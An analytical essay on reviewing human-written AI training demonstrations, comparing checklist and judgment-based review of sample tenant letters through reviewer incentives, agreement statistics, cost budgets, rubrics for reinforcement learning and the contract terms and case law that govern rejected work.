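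Payment by volume would encourage hasty acceptance even without a deadline. If a vendor pays £4 for each letter reviewed, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each earns £24 an hour, while one who glances at each letter and accepts it in two minutes earns £120. Accepting is also quicker than rejecting if only rejections need a written reason. If 5% of the letters are seeded and half of those are defective, the second reviewer would accept about 40 letters for every seeded defect she let through.

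Rewarding rejections instead encourages reviewers to reject sound letters. If 2% of letters have defects and managers expect a reviewer to reject 10%, she has to reject eight sound letters in every hundred. Unconventional letters are the easiest to fault, so writers would soon stop submitting them.

A bonus for passing a test has a less obvious weakness, which Liu and colleagues analyse mathematically. An annotator who knows she will comfortably pass can work only just well enough to do so. More test questions measure her effort more precisely, but they also let her aim closer to the threshold. If her effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether she passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. When she adjusts her effort to the test, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 removes a little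 under 60% of it. This result is theoretical, and their experiment with the 90 annotators didn't test it.

### How agreement becomes a checklist

Many projects judge reviewers by how often they agree with one another. Suppose 70% of reviewers would reject Response D because it is blunt. A reviewer who thinks it is a good letter will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time if she accepts it and 70% if she rejects it. If her pay or her place on the project depends on agreement, she has a reason to predict her colleagues' verdicts rather than give her own.

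Verdicts are easiest to predict when they rest on features everyone can see, such as a polite opening, a date, and a length of about 200 words. Reviewers who rely on these will agree more often, and the project will report higher reliability. But the landlord checklist will in effect be back, and Response B will fail on length again. The new list would be worse than the old one in one respect, because it isn't written down and so nobody can correct it.

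This account of how reviewers would respond is inference, but research shows that agreement can rise while the work stays the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels first with those of individual people and then with the majority vote of the same people. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08 higher on average with the majority vote, although the texts and the models' labels had not changed. The paper notes that a majority vote may override a defensible minority reading. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people tend to adopt a model's suggestions, so giving everyone the same suggestions raises agreement whether or not the suggestions are correct.

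High agreement can also hide a faulty scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. The models agreed closely on the question about violence, with an alpha of 0.758. But the estimated difficulties of moving from each answer to the next were out of order, a sign that the five-point scale wasn't working as intended.

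Edwin Chen of Surge AI goes further, arguing in a podcast by the software company Weights & Biases that agreement between annotators fails as a measure for complex work such as poetry. That seems too strong, since a reviewer who disagrees with everyone may not be reading the work. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI in education, more usefully suggests using agreement to find where people disagree and why, instead of requiring it to reach a threshold such as a kappa of 0.8. For Response D, this would mean asking both sides for their reasons and deciding whether the guidance should cover bluntness.

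### Appeals

Letting writers appeal can help check reviewers. As with disputes over authorship, someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, and that person should grade the letter before seeing the earlier verdict.

Appeals can reveal wrongful rejections but not wrongful acceptances, because writers never complain that a weak letter was accepted. Suppose a reviewer rejects 100 letters, the writers appeal against ten, and six appeals succeed. Her error rate on rejections could be 6% if the other 90 writers accepted that she was right, or much higher if they were afraid to complain. Rereading 30 of those 90 letters, chosen at random, would help to show which. A vendor also shouldn't penalise a reviewer for every successful appeal, or she will learn to accept letters from writers who argue.

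Reviewers also need a way to challenge the panel. In Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014), examiners complained that online training gave them too few chances to ask questions about the mark scheme. The concern was strongest among those who marked extended answers, which call for more judgment. A reviewer who fails a seeded item but can explain their answer may have found a mistake in the item or a gap in the guidance.

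### Training models on reviewers' choices

A developer can also test reviewers by training models on the demonstrations they accept. Suppose two reviewers sort the same pool of 5,000 letters. The developer trains one copy of a model on 2,000 of the letters the first reviewer accepted, another on 2,000 the second accepted, and a third on 2,000 drawn at random from the pool, all with the same settings. Experts then compare the three models' answers to new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. If a reviewer's model does no better than the third, her review made no improvement that the experts could see.

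The two selections will probably overlap a good deal, which makes a difference harder to detect. The developer could instead train one model on letters that only the first reviewer accepted and another on letters that only the second accepted. This tests the disagreement directly, although it leaves fewer letters for training.

The published evidence for this approach is thin. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues remarked that data from different vendors produced markedly different models, but they gave no figures and didn't describe the comparison. The vendors' prompts or topics may have differed as well as the quality of their writing. Touvron and colleagues also reported notably better results after replacing millions of examples from other sources with a smaller number from their own vendors. This changed both the source and the quality of the data, so the result can't show how much careful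 review contributed.

Surge says it routinely runs such tests on its workers' output. Chen told Lenny's Podcast that the company combines the results with other signals about workers to learn, for instance, whether someone is better at poetry or technical documentation. He compares this to how search engines rank web pages, where removing the worst pages and finding the best are separate problems. He gave no results that an outsider could check.

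Liu and colleagues doubt that a developer can judge individual annotators this way, because a finished model is trained on a mix of work from many people and other AI systems. Surge's method could avoid that problem if it trains a separate model on each worker's output, but one worker may not write enough to change a model measurably.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained comparable models on batches that human reviewers graded differently. The closest is the 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, in which people chose between demonstrations and machine-written replacements. It showed that these choices could improve a training set, but it compared ways of using them, not better and worse reviewers. Thomas and colleagues recommend testing whether systems trained on a set of labels improve learning, but they don't report such a test.

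One likely reason is the expert time required. Detecting that one reviewer's model wins 55% of comparisons takes about 780 prompts, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. At ten minutes a comparison, that is 130 hours, more than it would take to grade 1,000 demonstrations twice. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models, so the developer should repeat each run. The reviewers may have finished the project before the developer has an answer.

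The test also can't show whether a reviewer was right about Response D. It is one letter in a batch of 2,000, and removing it wouldn't measurably change the model's writing. Even if one reviewer's model clearly won, the result wouldn't show which of her decisions made the difference.

Any fault in the final comparison will also distort the verdict on the reviewers. If the experts skim, they may prefer courteous letters that make no demand, and the reviewer who accepted Response A will look better. The risk is greatest when the people who trained the reviewers also judge the models, because they will favor their own taste both times. Someone who has managed rented flats and knows which letters made her return a deposit would be a better judge.

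## What checklist review saves a vendor

Holistic grades, second versions and expert spot checks all take time from people who are expensive to hire. A vendor with thousands of writers therefore has good commercial reasons to use a checklist, even if it knows the checklist will sometimes give Response A the higher score.

### Shorter reviews and cheaper reviewers

A reviewer can apply the landlord checklist without deciding whether the landlord would pay. She looks for the date, the address and the amount, reads the letter once for tone and spelling, and uses software to count the words. Four minutes should be enough. A grader has to study the tenant's situation, weigh the letter's strengths against its faults, compare it with the anchors and write down her reasons, so 12 minutes is more realistic.

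The vendor can also hire from a larger pool, since anyone who reads carefully can spot a missing date. According to Mercor's *How To Earn Money Training AI Models Remotely (2026)*, the criteria for entry-level work are writing quality, consistency in applying guidelines, and the ability to explain one's reasoning, none of which requires knowledge of housing law. Reviewers' pay matters because projects need many of them. *Human + AI* (Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues, 2025) describes projects at the vendor Centific, which have one reviewer for every two or three annotators and where reviewers cost more than annotators.

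Checklist reviewers also need less training. Suppose a new reviewer spends four hours at $20 an hour learning what each item means, while a new grader spends 20 hours at $45 an hour on anchors, practice and a test. Training costs $80 for each reviewer and $900 for each grader, so a project that replaces ten people would save $8,200 by using the checklist.

### One vendor's process for labels

*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a Centific project that used itemised review. Workers marked names, passport numbers and other personal data in more than 40,000 texts in 13 languages or regional variants. They were labelling existing text, not writing demonstrations.

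Candidates had to score at least 85% on a test before they could do production work. At least two people then labelled each text, and software compared their labels. The project accepted a text if agreement reached a threshold of 85% to 100%, depending on the language. Texts below the threshold were meant to go to an expert reviewer, who chose the better submission and corrected it if necessary. She had a form that the annotators couldn't see, with a drop-down list of three errors: a missing label, a wrong label, or a label on the wrong stretch of text.

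Even with such a short list, Centific had experts review only 10–15% of the data in production, which Meena and colleagues attribute to the time and cost involved and the large volume of work. Training also took a while. In most languages, annotators worked through 1,000 to 1,200 texts in training, followed by about 4,000 in production.

A vendor could adapt the agreement threshold to demonstrations by comparing two reviewers' forms instead of two writers' letters. If the form has five yes-or-no items, one difference lowers agreement to 80%, so a threshold of 85% would send every disputed letter to a senior reviewer.

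### One score for each worker

Centific's reviews also gave each annotator a quality score. Managers watched the scores and counts of each type of error on a dashboard, and decided whom to retrain, remove or give more work. A score like this is convenient for a large vendor because no manager could know the work of all its contractors. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

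Because checklist review is convenient, managers may be tempted to act on too little evidence. Suppose a vendor scores each writer on 20 reviewed letters from live work and warns anyone who scores below 85%. A writer whose letters pass 90% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of getting a warning through bad luck.

A bad checklist would also distort the scores. Somebody who always wrote letters like Response A would score 100%, while somebody who always wrote 270-word letters like Response B would score zero. Managers who used the dashboard to assign work would then give more of it to the weaker writer.

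### Checks that software can do

Software can take over some checklist items altogether. Rajgarhia and colleagues built tools for people writing prompts that contained invented personal data. The software counted words in several scripts, identified the language, and warned writers when their recent prompts were too alike. GPT-4o checked whether each prompt fitted its assigned subject and purpose, and gave a reason. Reviewers still had to judge what Rajgarhia and colleagues call implicit criteria, such as whether the language suited the region.

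To test the tools, two separate groups completed 100 tasks in each language, one with the tools and one without. Average handling time, which includes writing and review, was about 43% lower with the tools. The reduction ranged from 15% to 70% across languages. But the tools also supplied fake passport numbers and addresses, which writers would otherwise have had to look up or invent. The researchers did not measure the effect of each tool separately, so the automated checks may account for only a small part of the reduction. The comparison measured only time, so it doesn't show whether the faster group wrote equally good prompts.

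Software could probably check most items on the landlord checklist, leaving a person to judge politeness. If judging politeness took one minute per letter, a reviewer could finish 1,000 letters in under 17 hours.

### The cost of reviewing 1,000 letters

The budget below compares the two approaches for a batch of 1,000 letters, using invented times and wages. It assumes that a second version takes 45 minutes to write and that two judges each spend 10 minutes comparing it with the first. The 59 expert checks are the sample size from the earlier spot-check example.

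| Work | Time | Hourly pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checklist plan:** one review of each letter | 1,000 × 4 minutes | $20 | **$1,333** |
| One grade for each letter | 1,000 × 12 minutes | $45 | $9,000 |
| A second grade for 200 letters | 200 × 12 minutes | $45 | $1,800 |
| Second versions and comparisons for 50 letters | 50 × 65 minutes | $45 | $2,438 |
| Expert spot checks | 59 × 30 minutes | $120 | $3,540 |
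| **Judgment-based plan:** total | | | **$16,778** |

The judgment-based plan costs $16.78 a letter, about 12.6 times as much as the checklist plan at $1.33. The extra hours raise the cost more than the higher wages do. If everybody earned $20 an hour, the judgment-based plan would still cost 4.9 times as much, because it takes 324 hours instead of 67. Higher wages multiply the cost by a further 2.6.

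The first grade accounts for about half of the difference between the plans, so the 12-minute assumption matters most. The graders who marked answers about Korean culture took 150 seconds each, although some had clearly skimmed. At that speed, the first grade would cost $1,875, not much more than the checklist.

### What the work pays

Published wages make $20 plausible for a checklist reviewer. Cunningham (2026) reports in *Teaching AI to think* that 30.3% of AI trainers earn $15–20 an hour, 19.1% earn $50–75, and 6.1% earn $100 or more. Deel's *State of Global Hiring Report* explains that the data come from contracts on Deel's hiring and payroll platform, so they may not represent the whole industry. The figures also don't separate reviewers from writers.

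The $45 for a grader is within the average range of $25–53 that Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives for mid-level work, which includes assessing long AI outputs. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* mentions a Mercor job that pays generalists $50 an hour to check AI search results for errors. Grading poems could cost much more, since Mint reports that Mercor pays some poets as much as $150.

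Expert pay is the hardest to estimate. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* puts the median advertised rate for law roles in early December 2026 between $20 and $141 an hour, depending on the platform. Some of that gap may reflect recruitment in different countries. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney.

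Putting low and high wages from these sources into the budget gives:

| Hourly pay for checklist reviewer, grader and expert | Checklist plan | Judgment-based plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15, $25 and $20 | $1,000 | $7,944 | 7.9 |
| $20, $45 and $120 (the original assumptions) | $1,333 | $16,778 | 12.6 |
| $20, $53 and $400 | $1,333 | $27,391 | 20.5 |

These totals cover only workers' pay. A vendor also has to pay for recruitment, managers and software.

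Information about time limits and project sizes is patchier. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people spent hours on each task. The project was paused two days after one worker, Katya, started, and cancelled a few days later. On the project bianet describes, the workforce tripled, and one worker's hours fell from about twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. AI Productivity, a secondary source that may not be reliable, says Mercor ended a project with roughly 5,000 people and cut pay on its labelling work for Meta from $21 to $16 an hour.

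Some demonstrations take very little time to write. Bhatia (2026), in *Post-training an LLM with human data*, describes a Prolific tutorial in which people rewrote a model's answers in the style of a pirate. Ten people finished 100 rewrites in 64 minutes. Prolific allowed two minutes for each rewrite and paid about £15 an hour, so each one cost about 50p in pay. A 12-minute grade at the same hourly rate would cost £3, six times as much as the writing, which would be hard to justify for this kind of task.

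### When the dearer plan pays for itself

For the landlord letters, the judgment-based plan costs $15,444 more than the checklist. If 100 of the 1,000 letters are bad, and the checklist misses 60 of them while the judgment-based plan misses 20, the judgment-based plan catches 40 more. It pays for itself if each of those 40 letters would have caused a loss of at least $386. The break-even loss would be $1,544 per letter if the plan caught only 10 more, and $154 if it caught 100 more in a worse batch.

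At 45 minutes and $45 an hour, a letter costs about $34 to write, which is far too little for the savings on replacements to justify the more expensive plan. Weak letters can only cause a larger loss through their effect on the model. One weak letter among thousands will hardly matter, but 40 letters that all fail to make a demand might. Fewer than 100 good e-mails were enough to change how the PLLuM models used punctuation.

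The loss can also be judged by the cost of fixing the model later. Suppose the customer would have to spend $50,000 to trace the fault, buy new letters and train again. The judgment-based plan is then worth the extra money if it makes this at least 31 percentage points less likely. A customer training a model for legal advice might expect a reduction that large, but one training a model to write birthday messages probably wouldn't.

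As a cheaper compromise, the vendor could apply the checklist to all 1,000 letters, have graders read a random 200 once, and keep the 59 expert checks, for a total of $6,673. Many bad letters would remain, but the vendor would learn whether the batch as a whole was mediocre. If it was, grading the other 800 letters would cost another $7,200.

### Rubrics as a product

AI developers now buy rubrics, which gives vendors another reason to itemise quality. Developers use the rubrics for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Software can score code by running it, but no such test exists for an advertisement or a financial analysis. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria that can serve as tests instead.

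A rubric can cover a single prompt. One for the tenant's request might look like this:

| Item | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the landlord kept £900 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for the money or an itemised account | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sets a date for a reply | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions the photographs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Is polite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **2** | **10** |

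A language model can check each item, and the total score becomes the reward. The rubric does much better than the general checklist for formal letters because its author had this tenant in mind. But the letter that invites the landlord to keep some of the money would also score 10, so reinforcement learning would reward a model for writing it.

Writing 1,000 rubrics at half an hour each and $45 an hour would cost $22,500, more than the whole judgment-based plan. Few vendors would spend that just to review demonstrations. But if the customer is already buying rubrics, the vendor can use them to review the demonstrations at little extra cost. The same people can do both jobs. Contrary Research describes Mercor as offering fine-tuning data, rubrics and reinforcement learning environments through its network of experts.

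A rubric is a weak check on a demonstration if the same person wrote both. On Katya's project, workers wrote an ideal answer first and then listed what made it ideal, so the answer was bound to satisfy the list. Other people reviewed the work, but they would have needed to question the list as well as the answer.

### The best case for a checklist

A good checklist makes reviewers look for serious failures every time, while holistic graders have no list to remind them. If one item is "look up every law the letter cites", even a tired reviewer has to look them up.

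Checklists also give writers feedback they can use. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* includes a sample rubric for demonstrations, with nine components including accuracy, completeness and tone. The reviewer marks each component as perfect or as having minor or major errors, and a project can reject any response with a major error. A writer who sees "major error" beside "completeness" can tell where the response fell short, which a grade of 2 wouldn't show. Reviewers can also tag the faulty passage itself, though Mercor notes that this requires more investment in software.

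The strongest argument for a checklist may be that it remains when reviewers leave. A shared sense of quality is hard to pass on when a workforce triples or a project replaces its reviewers. Mercor recommends logging every clarification and numbering each version of the instructions, because newcomers struggle to catch up when decisions are recorded only in a chat channel. Anchors preserve some of a grading team's standard, but a new grader still has to work out why a level 5 letter is better than a level 4 letter.

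Explicit criteria can also prevent needless disagreement. Bhatia argues that much apparent carelessness among annotators comes from vague instructions. When Prolific's participants compared answers, they had to choose the more helpful one, defined as more detailed, practical and directly useful, rather than the one they preferred. This probably made the verdicts more consistent, but it also meant that more detail counted as better, which isn't true of every letter.

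Mercor advises making a rubric "extremely comprehensive and as objective as possible", but these aims conflict. Its sample rubric is comprehensive partly because it includes clarity and tone, which reviewers must judge for themselves. The more objective items can penalize good answers. The sample, written for a project that uses American English, treats British spelling as a minor error, so a letter to an English landlord could lose marks for spelling that is correct for its reader.

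### What the $1,333 leaves out

The cost of a four-minute review doesn't include the work of writing the checklist, answering questions about it and keeping it up to date. Centific analysed its annotators' disagreements every week and revised the guidelines, even though it was only checking labels.

Rework can cost more than the review itself. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 letters fail, and each takes a writer ten minutes to correct at $45 an hour and a reviewer another four minutes to check. That adds $1,767. The judgment-based plan would involve rework too, but a rigid checklist adds unnecessary rework. If half of the failed letters were good ones that ran over 200 words, the vendor would spend $883 making them worse.

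Workers may also bear part of the cost. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says that workers largely train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense. The article cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who averaged 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. If the same proportion applied to checklist reviewers, a rate of $20 an hour would come to about $13 for each hour worked. Paying for all their time would raise the cost of the batch to about $2,050.

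The largest omission from the vendor's savings is the harm done by weak letters that pass review, because the customer bears most of it. If 60 weak letters meet every requirement, the vendor's dashboard shows 60 acceptances, and their writers get higher quality scores.

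## What a checklist settles in a contract

A customer that discovers those 60 weak letters may want its money back. If the contract defines an acceptable letter as one that meets the checklist, the vendor can show that all 60 did and keep the payment. If the contract requires letters that are "useful to the user", the customer has a stronger complaint, but it has to convince someone outside the project that the letters aren't useful. Both sides may therefore prefer a checklist even when neither is trying to save money on review.

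### What published agreements provide

AI developers and vendors seldom publish the contracts they sign, but several have published standard terms. Google's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) and Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) cover the services each company buys from many kinds of suppliers. Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021) is a data vendor's template for contracts with its customers. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) applies to customers who order without signing a separate contract, and Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* is between a vendor and its own workers. None of the terms discussed here mentions written demonstrations, so applying them to the landlord letters is inference.

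Each agreement leaves the details of a job to a separate document, such as a statement of work. A checklist or a judgment-based standard would go in that document. The general terms determine what happens when the customer doesn't like the result.

| Agreement | Time to review | If the buyer says nothing | Rejected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 business days | The work counts as accepted | The supplier corrects it for free, or Google doesn't pay |
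| Anthropic | No fixed period | No rule | The supplier can invoice only for accepted work |
| Appen | 5 business days | The work counts as accepted | Appen makes revisions that fit the statement of work |
| Claru AI | 30 days | No rule | The worker has 5 days to correct it, after which Claru can allow more time or reject it |

The terms tend to favour whoever drafted them. Google's *Inbound Services Agreement* lets Google reject work that falls short of the agreement's warranties or specifications, as long as it explains why in writing. The 2022 version made such a rejection "final", but the 2024 version drops that word. Appen disclaims any warranty of quality or accuracy and promises only that its services will be consistent with generally accepted industry standards. If they aren't, it redoes the work or, failing that, refunds the fee. Scale AI supplies output "as is" under its online terms,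 and most fees are non-refundable.

Under Appen's template, a customer also counts as having accepted work once it makes "productive use" of it, so a customer that trained a model on the landlord letters couldn't easily reject them afterwards.

### A rejected batch

Suppose a customer orders 1,000 letters at $60 each, on terms like Google's, and the statement of work contains the original checklist. The customer finds that 120 letters exceed the 200-word limit and rejects them with a one-line explanation. The vendor counts the words too and agrees. Its writers spend ten minutes shortening each letter, which costs $900 at $45 an hour. The customer pays $52,800 for the other 880 letters and $7,200 for the corrected ones. They might argue about whether the sender's address counts towards the limit, but adding one line to the checklist would settle that for every later batch.

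Now suppose the statement of work asks for letters that are useful to the user. The customer rejects 300 letters because they read like Response A, which leaves $18,000 in dispute. The vendor's senior reviewer thinks most of them would work as a friendly first approach. Rewriting all 300 would take 225 hours and cost $10,125, and the customer might not like the new versions any better.

| | Checklist | "Useful to the user" |
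|---|---|---|
| What the customer has to show | An item that the letter fails | Why the letter wouldn't help the tenant |
| How the vendor can answer | With a recount, or by arguing that the item is ambiguous | With another expert's opinion, or similar letters that the customer accepted before |
| Who can decide | Almost anyone | Someone who understands deposit disputes |
| When rework ends | When the letter meets the item | When the customer is satisfied or the two sides give up |

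If the two sides can't agree, they need an outsider to decide. Under Scale AI's online terms, for example, executives from both companies first try to settle a dispute, and after 15 business days either company can take it to a single arbitrator. An arbitrator can count words but may know nothing about deposits. If each side hires a housing expert at $120 an hour to read the 300 letters for 15 minutes each, the two experts will cost $18,000, which is the whole amount in dispute. Legal fees would be extra. Reading a sample would be cheaper, but the experts might still disagree.

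The vendor will probably rewrite the letters or give up the payment, whoever is right. A vendor that expects this will ask for a checklist before it signs, or charge more to cover the risk.

### American law doesn't require a checklist

In the United States, at least, a contract doesn't have to define quality by a checklist, because courts can enforce vaguer standards. Google's and Anthropic's agreements both require work of "professional quality", performed with reasonable skill and care, which can't be reduced to a checklist. Google keeps this warranty even after it accepts a batch, so a customer with similar terms might still have a claim over the 60 weak letters.

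A contract can also make payment depend on the buyer's satisfaction. The California Supreme Court's *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958) explains how such clauses work. Peter Mattei, a property developer, agreed to buy land from Amelia Hopper for $57,500 to build a shopping centre. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase, which depended on his estate agents obtaining leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper backed out before the 120 days ended. She argued that they had never had a binding contract, because Mattei could have escaped simply by claiming to be dissatisfied. The trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed.

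The California Supreme Court divided satisfaction clauses into two groups. If the clause concerns commercial value or quality, operative fitness, or mechanical utility, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or judgment, the buyer may reject the work whenever his dissatisfaction is honest. The court put Mattei's leases in the second group because judging them involved so many factors, including their length, the rent, and the tenants' finances and businesses. Mattei's duty to judge the leases in good faith was enough to make the contract binding.

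California courts still had to decide which test applied to a given contract. In *Kadner v. Shields* (1971), Shields argued on appeal that the trial court should have used the reasonable-person test and that, in any case, there was no substantial evidence of good faith. The general rule has lasted, and Wade's *Breach of Contract Containing Satisfaction Clause Law Elements and Defense*, a lawyer's guide, cites a 2010 California case for it.

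A poem about the moon would presumably count as a matter of taste. The landlord letters are harder to classify. The customer is buying them for a commercial product, which suggests the reasonable-person test, but a letter's usefulness depends on about as many factors as a lease's suitability. The two sides can reduce the uncertainty by writing the test they want into the contract.

The choice of test affects what each side must prove. Under the reasonable-person test, the vendor can bring in experts who would have accepted the letters. Under the good-faith test, their opinion matters much less, because a customer with an honest but unusual taste for stern letters can reject gentle ones. The vendor would instead need evidence that the complaint isn't genuine. The court quoted a standard legal reference work for the point that a buyer who says he is dissatisfied may only be dissatisfied with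 the contract. A customer that cancels its legal-advice model and finds fault with 300 letters the next day will have trouble showing good faith. Its case will be much stronger if its reviewers graded the letters blind, before the cancellation, and wrote down their reasons.

These rules come from California law, which Anthropic and Scale AI both choose in their published agreements. Other contracts may be subject to different rules, particularly outside the United States. The contract also has to include a satisfaction clause. Google's terms, for instance, let it reject a supplier's work only if the work fails a warranty or specification, so a customer with similar terms would have to write its standard of usefulness into the specifications.

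### What outsiders can verify

The law permits judgment-based standards, but they can still be expensive to enforce. Economists distinguish between what two parties can observe and what they can verify to an outsider. The vendor and the customer may both know that a letter is weak, but if neither can prove it to an arbitrator at a sensible cost, a payment term that depends on the letter's quality is unenforceable in practice.

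Paying writers per letter, based only on what an outsider can verify, encourages them to hurry, just as paying reviewers per letter does. At $34 for each letter that meets the checklist, a careful writer who takes 45 minutes earns about $45 an hour, while one who stops after 15 minutes with something like Response A earns $136 an hour. Raising the payment per letter would only make stopping early more attractive. The vendor could instead pay by the hour or make part of the payment depend on someone's judgment of the letter.

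Employers often choose the second option. *Objective versus Subjective Performance Indicators in Incentive Contracts* cites research published in 2003, which found that nearly two-thirds of sampled companies based bonuses partly on subjective assessments of individual performance. Employees usually expect to work for the same company next year, so they have some reason to trust it to pay a bonus that no court would enforce. A vendor on a three-month project has much less reason to trust its client.

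### Promises backed by future business

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because they want to go on dealing with each other. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) is one of the best-known papers on the subject. The basic calculation is simple. Suppose a customer promises a bonus at the end of each quarter if it judges the letters to be good. If it refuses to pay for good letters, it saves the bonus, but the vendor stops believing its promises and the relationship ends. The customer therefore has a financial reason to pay only if the bonus is no larger than the value of the future business:

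largest credible bonus = (value per quarter − value of the next-best arrangement) / discount rate

Suppose the relationship is worth $100,000 a quarter to the customer, which discounts future money at 10% a quarter and has no other source of letters. The future business is then worth $100,000 / 0.10, or $1 million today. The vendor shouldn't rely on a discretionary payment larger than that. In practice, the limit is likely to be much lower:

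| Situation | Largest credible bonus |
|---|---|
| The relationship continues indefinitely | $1,000,000 |
| There is a 20% chance each quarter that the project ends anyway | About $267,000 |
| The customer could get $90,000 a quarter from a checklist-based contract | $100,000 |
| Both sides know that this is the last quarter | $0 |

The third row illustrates a surprising result from *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994). When contracts based on objective measures work well enough, promises based on subjective judgment can become impossible to sustain, even if those promises would otherwise have produced the best possible outcome. Baker and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that a firm then has too good an alternative if it breaks its promise. Better checklists could therefore make it impossible to keep judgment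 in a contract, even if judgment is still the better way to choose letters.

Baker and colleagues also show that objective and subjective measures can sometimes reinforce each other. Suppose the vendor needs $150,000 a quarter on top of its basic fee to make careful work worthwhile, but trusts the customer to pay a bonus of at most $100,000. If the customer pays $80,000 for measurable results, only $70,000 depends on the customer's promise. The measurable part will still draw some effort towards the checklist, so the customer should keep it as small as the $100,000 limit allows.

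The formula assumes that the vendor can recognise a broken promise, which is difficult when the promise depends on taste. A customer may refuse to pay the bonus because it honestly dislikes the letters. The vendor will lose good customers if it stops working with a customer after every refusal, but it can be cheated if it never does. Sharing the reviewers' grades and reasons makes it easier to tell an honest refusal from a broken promise.

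A bonus pool removes the customer's temptation to save money by grading too harshly. The customer commits in advance to paying two vendors a fixed total, say $20,000, and uses its judgment only to decide how to divide it. But each vendor's share depends only on how it compares with the other, so if both agree to take less care, they can still expect about $10,000 each.

The future business may also disappear for reasons unrelated to quality. On 20 January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract after a strategic review, and that all projects would stop by 19 March. A vendor that had done extra work that January in return for a favour in June would not have received the favour. Appen told investors in its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) that it had no prior knowledge of the decision. Its *Update on cost management* (2024) put the previous year's revenue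 from Google at $82.8 million, with a gross margin of 26%, or about $21.5 million. Total revenue fell by 14.2% in FY24, mainly because of this loss, according to Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025). Appen calls the agreement a "global inbound services contract", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it used Google's standard form.

### Cover for the people who judge

A checklist also protects reviewers whose judgment outsiders don't trust. Suppose a writer complains that a reviewer rejected her letter unfairly. If the reviewer can point to a missing date, his reputation doesn't matter. But if he rejected the letter because he thinks it "wouldn't move the landlord", the writer, her manager and perhaps the customer have to rely on his judgment. They might do that for a housing lawyer with thirty years' experience, but probably not for an anonymous contractor who joined the project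 last week.

A checklist also protects the customer's manager who approves the $60,000 invoice. If the model later writes weak letters, she can show her finance department that every demonstration met the specification. If she had approved the batch because it read well, the failure would look like her own mistake. She may choose the checklist for this reason even if she privately thinks reviewers would choose better letters without it. Reviewers and managers who have worked with the same colleagues for several years need this protection less, because those colleagues have seen how often they are right.

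### Terms that could carry judgment

Contracts can include judgment without leaving everything to one side's opinion. A right to end the contract is the term with the clearest precedent. Anthropic can end its agreement for convenience by written notice, with immediate effect unless the notice specifies otherwise. It then pays for accepted work already invoiced, and for other work in proportion to how much the supplier had completed. A disappointed customer therefore doesn't have to prove that the letters are bad. Anthropic's supplier has no matching right, and in Appen's template neither side can end the contract without a serious breach or an insolvency. A supplier also has less reason to trust a customer to pay a discretionary bonus if that customer can leave at any moment, so it might ask for three months' notice.

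Payment by time has a precedent too, since many workers earn an hourly wage. Google's and Anthropic's agreements both mention "stated rates" for services, so they appear to allow something similar for vendors. At 45 minutes a letter, the batch would take 750 hours, which comes to $60,000 at $80 an hour. Writers would have no reason to stop at 15 minutes or to hurry at all, and if they took an hour over each letter, the bill would rise to $80,000. A cap on total hours would limit the bill but bring back some pressure to rush near the end.

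In a pilot, the vendor writes a small batch before the customer commits to a large one. Annotation Labs, a data-labelling vendor, advertises a free pilot study, which is evidence that pilots exist in the trade but not that customers pay for them. A paid pilot of 100 letters would cost $6,000, which the vendor would keep even if the customer disliked the letters. The two sides would find out whether they agree on what makes a good letter before $60,000 depended on it. The vendor might put its best writers on the pilot and replace them later, so the contract should require some of them to stay.

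The two sides could also grade perhaps 20 of the pilot's letters together, write down their reasons, and attach the letters to the contract as agreed samples. An arbitrator could then decide whether a disputed letter was closer to the accepted samples or the rejected ones, which is easier than deciding whether it was useful. Examiners use graded samples, called anchors, in much the same way, but the acceptance clauses in the agreements above don't provide for them. Samples could be added to Claru AI's agreement through its platform, since any quality standards shown there when a worker accepts a project become part of the contract.

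A joint panel would decide disputes that the samples don't settle. Suppose the vendor and the customer each appoint one member and choose a third together. If each member spent 12 minutes on each of 60 letters drawn from the 300 in dispute, the panel would work 36 hours in total and cost $1,620 at $45 an hour. If it found that 45 of the 60 weren't useful, the customer could withhold 75% of the disputed $18,000 and pay the remaining $4,500. The sample could misrepresent the full 300, so both sides would have to agree beforehand to accept the result.

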